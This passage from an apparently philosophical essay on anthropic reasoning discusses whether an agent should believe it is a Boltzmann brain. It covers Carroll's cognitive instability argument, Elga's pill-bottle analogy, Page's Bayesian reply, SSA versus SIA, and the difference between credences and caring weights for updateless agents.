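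An agent can avoid most of these problems by predicting its percepts with weights that ignore the stakes, and counting the stakes only once, when it compares policies. The commenter's consequentialist reasons this way when it expects to see strange things but still acts as if it were on Earth. Pragmatic FDT, which looks for matches that the agent can exploit, and Oesterheld's theory of a fictional copy also don't require influence weights in the agent's beliefs. A two-ended bridge is still useful to an agent that has to learn which arm is its own, but the bridge's output end then needs to specify only what the agent's answers cause, not how much the results matter.

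## Whether an agent should believe it is a disconnected copy

An agent can plan as though it were in the robot and still think it is probably somewhere else. One argument from forum discussions of Boltzmann brains blurs this difference between planning and belief. According to this argument, if a statement implies that none of your actions matter, you can safely mark it false, because if it is true, your mistake has no consequences. "I am a Boltzmann brain" is such a statement, so you don't need to estimate its probability.

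As a rule for choosing, this works. Let *q* be your credence that nothing you do matters, *K* the value of that situation, and *V*(*a*) the value of action *a* if your actions do matter. Then

$$EU(a)=qK+(1-q)\,V(a)$$

and the best action is the one with the highest *V*(*a*), whether *q* is 0, 0.5 or 0.999. But for the same reason, the argument can't show that *q* is low. Someone who hears that her street has burned down may still ask a neighbour to water her plants, because the request matters only if the house is standing. She has no reason to conclude that it is standing.

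The rule also holds only if *K* is the same for every action. One reply to the forum argument was that a Boltzmann brain should spend its last fraction of a second on pleasant thoughts. If those thoughts have value, *K* depends on the action, so *q* matters, as it did in the choice between chocolate and exercise.

If you mark "I am a disconnected copy" as false and actually believe it, the probability you gave that statement moves to the remaining possibilities, which can change your beliefs about the world. Suppose two cosmological theories are equally likely. Under Small, one observer has your evidence. Under Large, one ordinary observer and 999 Boltzmann brains have it. If you use SSA and count only observers with your evidence, each theory keeps a probability of one half, and the ordinary observer under Large gets 1/2000. If you then rule out being a Boltzmann brain and rescale, the probability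 of Small rises to 1000/1001, so you become nearly certain of Small without any new astronomical evidence. Under SIA, the same step makes the two theories equally likely.

### Why cosmology raises the question

According to Carroll, the problem arises if the universe lasts for an extremely long time and fluctuates in ways that could produce observers. Cosmologists' best-fitting model, ΛCDM, arguably meets both conditions. In this model, space contains a constant energy that makes it expand forever. Matter thins out, but quantum effects at the horizon, beyond which light can never reach us, keep empty space at a very low, permanent temperature. Empty space then keeps fluctuating, like gas in a box.

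Carroll estimates that Boltzmann brains form at the tiny rate of about *e* to the power −10<sup>66</sup>, but such a universe could last for a time of about *e* to the power 10<sup>122</sup>. Multiplying the rate by the time adds the exponents, and 10<sup>66</sup> is negligible next to 10<sup>122</sup>, so the expected number of Boltzmann brains is also about *e* to the power 10<sup>122</sup>. Carroll expects at most 10<sup>124</sup> ordinary observers, even with a generous allowance for simulated people.

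Noticing that you have arms doesn't help. Larger fluctuations produce people in offices with working telescopes, and although these are much rarer than bare brains, they still far outnumber the ordinary observers who have exactly your data. (Whether empty space really fluctuates in this way is disputed. Carroll and two colleagues have argued that its final quantum state never changes, so that nothing happens in it.)

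### Carroll's argument and remedy

Carroll calls theories dominated by Boltzmann brains *cognitively unstable*. The argument has four steps:

1. Your evidence seems to support a theory under which almost everyone with exactly your data is a random fluctuation.
2. You should reason as if you were a random pick from the observers with exactly your data, so if the theory is true, you are almost certainly a fluctuation.
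3. A fluctuation's memories, including what it seems to know of physics, have no connection to the world around it.
4. So if the theory is true, you have no reason to trust your evidence for it.

Carroll concludes that nobody can have good reason to believe a theory on which most observers are Boltzmann brains. Carroll accepts that we might live in such a universe, and doesn't argue that we can see we aren't Boltzmann brains, since nearly everyone who said so there would be wrong. Carroll instead proposes giving the whole theory a prior of zero, or very close to it, and defends this "if only on pragmatic grounds". Much like the forum argument, this gives a hypothesis a low probability because believing it would be useless.

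Instability also counts only against high credences. Someone who gives a 0.1% chance to being a Boltzmann brain can still trust her memories almost completely, so it is hard to see why the prior must be nearly zero.

Maggiani reports two other objections in *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains*. The philosopher Kotzen imagines a group that manipulates all your evidence, including your evidence about the group. You could never have good evidence that such a group exists, but if the theory were plausible in itself, it might still deserve more than a tiny credence. Elga imagines that people build sensors that will create a vast number of deceived simulated observers if a nuclear war starts, and none otherwise. If we must give almost no prior probability to any hypothesis under which deceived observers outnumber the rest, we can be nearly certain that either there will be no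 war or the sensors will fail. But nobody should think that building such sensors would prevent a war.

### Elga's pill bottle

Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, argues that beliefs about whether you are a Boltzmann brain only seem unstable. They seem so because either conclusion appears to undermine itself. If you conclude that you are a Boltzmann brain, you lose your reason for thinking so. If you conclude that you aren't, you can trust your cosmological evidence, which implies that you probably are.

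Elga compares this with a simpler case. You swallow a pill you think is aspirin and then read the bottle. According to the label, the drug is Labelscramble, which makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on pill bottles. If you took Labelscramble, you can't trust the label, but if you didn't, you can trust it, and it implies that you did.

You can resolve this by asking how likely you were to see those words under each hypothesis. If you were certain beforehand that only Labelscramble could make you see them, you should conclude that you have taken it, and that what you read happens to be true even though your eyes are unreliable. More realistically, someone may have mislabelled the bottle, it may hold some other hallucinogen, or your eyesight may be failing. If all of these were about equally likely to produce the words, you should be confident that something is wrong but unsure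 what. And if Labelscramble makes people see a hundred random characters, it almost always produces gibberish, so a legible label is strong evidence that you did not take it. In each case you reach a definite credence and then have no reason to abandon it.

Elga applies the same method to cosmology. If you may reasonably think you are an ordinary human even in a universe full of Boltzmann brains, evidence for such a universe poses no threat. If you may not, you have to compare a small universe in which you are human with a large one in which you are a Boltzmann brain. Boltzmann brains can have a far wider range of experiences than humans, so any particular orderly experience is much less likely for them. You should then conclude that the universe is small, despite the astronomical evidence. If that evidence were overwhelmingly strong, you would also have to consider other explanations, such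 as a conspiracy or a bout of insanity. Elga finds it implausible that the evidence could favour being a Boltzmann brain over all the alternatives. But if it did, the belief would be stable, because it would rest on how likely the evidence was, not on the reliability of your memory.

In *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, Page (2017) had already used the point about orderly experience to argue that ordinary Bayesian reasoning makes Carroll's rule unnecessary. Suppose there are 1,000 possible orderly observations and 999,000 disorderly ones. Theory *T*1 has only ordinary observers, spread evenly over the orderly observations. Theory *T*2 adds Boltzmann brains, spread evenly over all 1,000,000 observations, with 99 brains having each orderly observation for every ordinary observer who has it. Your orderly observation has a probability of 1/1,000 under *T*1 and about 1/1,000,000 under *T*2.

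This calculation treats you as a random pick from all observers. Elga acknowledges making an assumption of this kind. Other rules give very different results from the same data, as the table shows for theories that start out equally likely.

| Rule | Odds of *T*1 to *T*2 | Credence in being a Boltzmann brain |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, all observers | 990 to 1 | 0.1% |
| SSA, only observers with your evidence | 1 to 1 | 49.5% |
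| SIA | 1 to 100 | 98% |

Under SIA, one can become convinced that the universe is full of Boltzmann brains without knowing any cosmology. Maggiani points out that a medieval peasant looking at a cloud would already have very strong support for this hypothesis, since such a universe contains so many observers who see that cloud.

The rule in the first row also gives implausible results. Carroll repeats an example from the physicists Hartle and Srednicki, in which there is an even chance that a trillion intelligent creatures float in Jupiter's atmosphere. If you count yourself as a random intelligent observer in the solar system, being human reduces that chance to less than 1%, although nobody has looked. Page's argument uses the same kind of inference, in which *T*2 loses probability because it contains many observers who are obviously not you.

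One could also use the argument against the liberal view of computation, under which Putnam's wall runs every program. *A relatively brief explanation of Boltzmann Brains* asks why computations of orderly experiences would outnumber computations of chaotic ones on that view. If they don't, your orderly experience is evidence against the view.

### Denying a premise

Some reject the assumption that you are a random pick from the observers with your data. Hartle and Srednicki regard "I am typical of the observers with my data" as an extra hypothesis, which you may replace with "I am one of the ordinary ones". Carroll thinks this "seems like cheating", because the observers can't tell from their data which kind they are. Maggiani adds an argument from the philosopher David Builes that being an ordinary observer is neither a simpler hypothesis nor a better explanation than being the other kind,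 because the two possibilities share the same universe and evidence and differ only in which observer is you.

Carroll's objection applies to the coupling filter for bridge hypotheses, because the filter relies on wiring that the agent can't inspect. The motivation for the filter is again a reason to act a certain way, not evidence about where the agent is.

Others argue that your evidence includes external facts, such as your having handled tables and telephones, and not just how things seem to you. A Boltzmann brain has never handled anything, so they conclude that you can rule out being one. Maggiani replies that a universe with enough Boltzmann brains also contains Boltzmann solar systems and galaxies. Their inhabitants handle tables as we do, but are wrong about the deep past and the distant sky. External evidence may therefore preserve our knowledge of everyday objects but not our knowledge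 of cosmology.

Saad's *Lessons from the Void* argues that Boltzmann brains are not conscious. It starts from a theory in which you can have an experience of a blue triangle only if your brain is in a state that would vary with the presence of blue triangles under good conditions. A Boltzmann brain's states don't vary with anything in this way, so it has no experiences. Anyone who is conscious can therefore infer that they are not a Boltzmann brain. A Boltzmann brain would go through the same inference, as Fallenstein's l-zombie would if someone ran it, but the brain has no conscious subject who could be misled.

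Saad sees that the larger fluctuations are a problem here too, because creatures in a big enough bubble do keep track of their surroundings. Saad proposes a much more radical answer, that the best interpretation of the entire universe determines which systems have which experiences. An interpretation is better if it is simple and gives the universe's inhabitants a lot of knowledge, so interpretations that fill the universe with deceived observers score badly. This would protect cosmology, but it would also make whether you have a headache depend on what happens in distant galaxies long after your death, which is a lot to accept for the sake of a cosmological model.

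Maggiani's own, less demanding solution is to treat ΛCDM as an *effective theory*, meaning one that works within a certain range and breaks down outside it. Physicists already treat quantum field theory this way, since it breaks down at very short distances. Astronomers have tested ΛCDM against billions of years of cosmic history, but they don't have to believe it holds over the vastly longer times in which Boltzmann brains would come to dominate. Under a deeper theory, the universe's empty phase might end early, for instance because the vacuum decays into a state of lower energy or because dark energy changes over time and leads to a collapse.

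This seems the most reasonable of the replies, because it explains how one can believe ΛCDM for ordinary purposes without believing its strangest consequence. It doesn't remove the problem entirely, because even if each theory with a vast number of Boltzmann brains has a low probability, there are many such theories. Maggiani concedes that keeping their combined probability low requires a further assumption against scepticism.

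### Waiting ten seconds

Gott (2008), in *Boltzmann Brains*, proposed counting to ten as a test of whether one is a Boltzmann brain. Most Boltzmann brains vanish almost at once, so when Gott still existed after the count, he concluded that he was not one.

The problem with counting to ten as a test is that when you finish, you have only your memory of having counted. Carroll replies to a similar test by arguing that, in a randomly fluctuating universe, almost everyone who remembers waiting a few seconds and finding everything in order has only just come into existence with that memory. Counting again would leave you with the same doubt.

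The test can fail even if your memory of it is accurate. Suppose there are 10<sup>30</sup> Boltzmann brains with your evidence for every ordinary observer, and one in 10<sup>20</sup> of them lasts ten seconds. Actually waiting ten seconds gives you strong evidence that you are an ordinary observer, but the odds are still ten billion to one that you are a Boltzmann brain. Waiting also doesn't help you plan, since a plan for the next minute matters only if you last that long, and you could have made the same plan without waiting.

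It may be better for an agent to ask what to expect next than whether it is a disconnected copy. In the forum discussion *Do you think you are a Boltzmann brain*, one person answers that only predictions are meaningful here, and that a well-formed world is a better prediction than chaos because it is simpler. You can't learn anything about unseen cases unless you start out favouring some possibilities over others. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the example of a function that maps each of the numbers 0 to 18 to one of those numbers. Suppose you see that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. If you treat all the functions that fit as equally likely, each possible value at 0 still has a probability of 1/19.

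In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) debate a theory that makes prediction fundamental. Müller holds that you are a pattern of information, which a long string of bits can represent, and that you are not located in any brain. On his view, a possible next experience is more likely the more easily the string can be compressed once that experience is added. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether you are a Boltzmann brain, and you should expect your experiences to continue as normal however many such brains there are.

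McQueen objects that the pattern must include information you aren't conscious of, because otherwise it couldn't make a person in dreamless sleep likely to wake up. In Müller's own example, an insect's nervous system may register the edge of a table before the insect is aware of it, which makes a fall predictable. The outer layers of a Boltzmann brain might likewise register the void around it, which would make its disintegration predictable. If McQueen is right, what you should expect depends on details of your state that you can't inspect.

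### What an updateless agent can leave open

An updateless agent doesn't divide a world's prior probability among its copies in that world. It therefore has no credence, high or low, that it is a Boltzmann brain, so Carroll's second step doesn't apply to it.

The agent can still use astronomy. Suppose Small and Large are equally likely a priori, and each contains one coupled astronomer. A measurement yields *D* with probability 0.1 under Small and 0.9 under Large. Large also contains any number of Boltzmann brains that seem to remember *D*. When the agent decides what to do on seeing *D*, these inert brains cancel out, leaving weights of 0.05 for Small and 0.45 for Large. The agent therefore acts as if Large were nine times as likely. It can build its instruments assuming Large is true, without first showing that its memory of *D* is genuine.

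In this theory, an agent can act as if it were coupled without believing that it is. The theory doesn't cover what the agent should expect, which is the question Yudkowsky wanted answered in *Forcing Anthropics*. One can add self-locating credences to answer it, but the agent's choices won't help to determine them.

### Credences and degrees of caring

Demski doubts that there is anything to add, since a robot would run equivalent code for credences and for degrees of caring. Suppose an agent gives each instance *i* a weight *w*<sub>i</sub> and chooses the action with the highest value of

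$$\sum_i w_i\,u_i(a)$$

where *u*<sub>i</sub>(*a*) is how good action *a* is if one looks only at instance *i*. The weights could be credences about which instance the agent is. They could also be a *caring measure*, which represents how much the agent cares about what happens at each instance. The sum is the same either way. Even learning looks the same. When the agent sees a red wall, it drops the instances that see a green one and rescales the rest, and one can describe this as updating a belief or as narrowing a concern.

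Demski is right as long as the weights are fixed, but whether they express care or credence affects what could justify changing them. An agent may decide to care less about copies that last only a second. If the weights express care, it can set the weights of those copies to zero without making a mistake, but caring less is no reason to change a credence.

The difference affects predictions. Suppose that under theory *A*, 99 of an agent's 100 copies will see a needle swing left and one will see it swing right, while under theory *B* all 100 will see it swing right. The theories start out equally likely, and the agent sees the needle swing right. If it gave equal credence to being each copy, it now favours *B* by 100 to 1. If it had instead made predictions by weighting each copy by how much it cared about that copy, and had cared only about copies that would see the needle swing right, the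 theories would still be equally likely. An agent could protect any theory from refutation by not caring about the copies that would see what the theory makes likely.

The two also come apart if the agent values true belief for its own sake. Suppose it knows that there is one coupled copy and 999 disconnected ones with the same evidence, and every copy has to state the same probability *p* that it is the coupled one. The penalty for error is the square of the distance from the truth, and the agent gives each disconnected copy's error a weight of *k*. It then wants to minimise

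$$(1-p)^2+999\,k\,p^2$$

and the best answer is *p* = 1/(1 + 999*k*). If every copy's accuracy matters equally, *p* is 0.1%, the actual proportion of coupled copies. If only the coupled copy's accuracy matters, *p* is 100%, and 999 copies are confidently wrong. With *k* at 0.01, *p* is about 9.1%. That figure combines how common the disconnected copies are with how much the agent cares about them, so it would mislead anyone who took it for an estimate of the agent's chance of being coupled.
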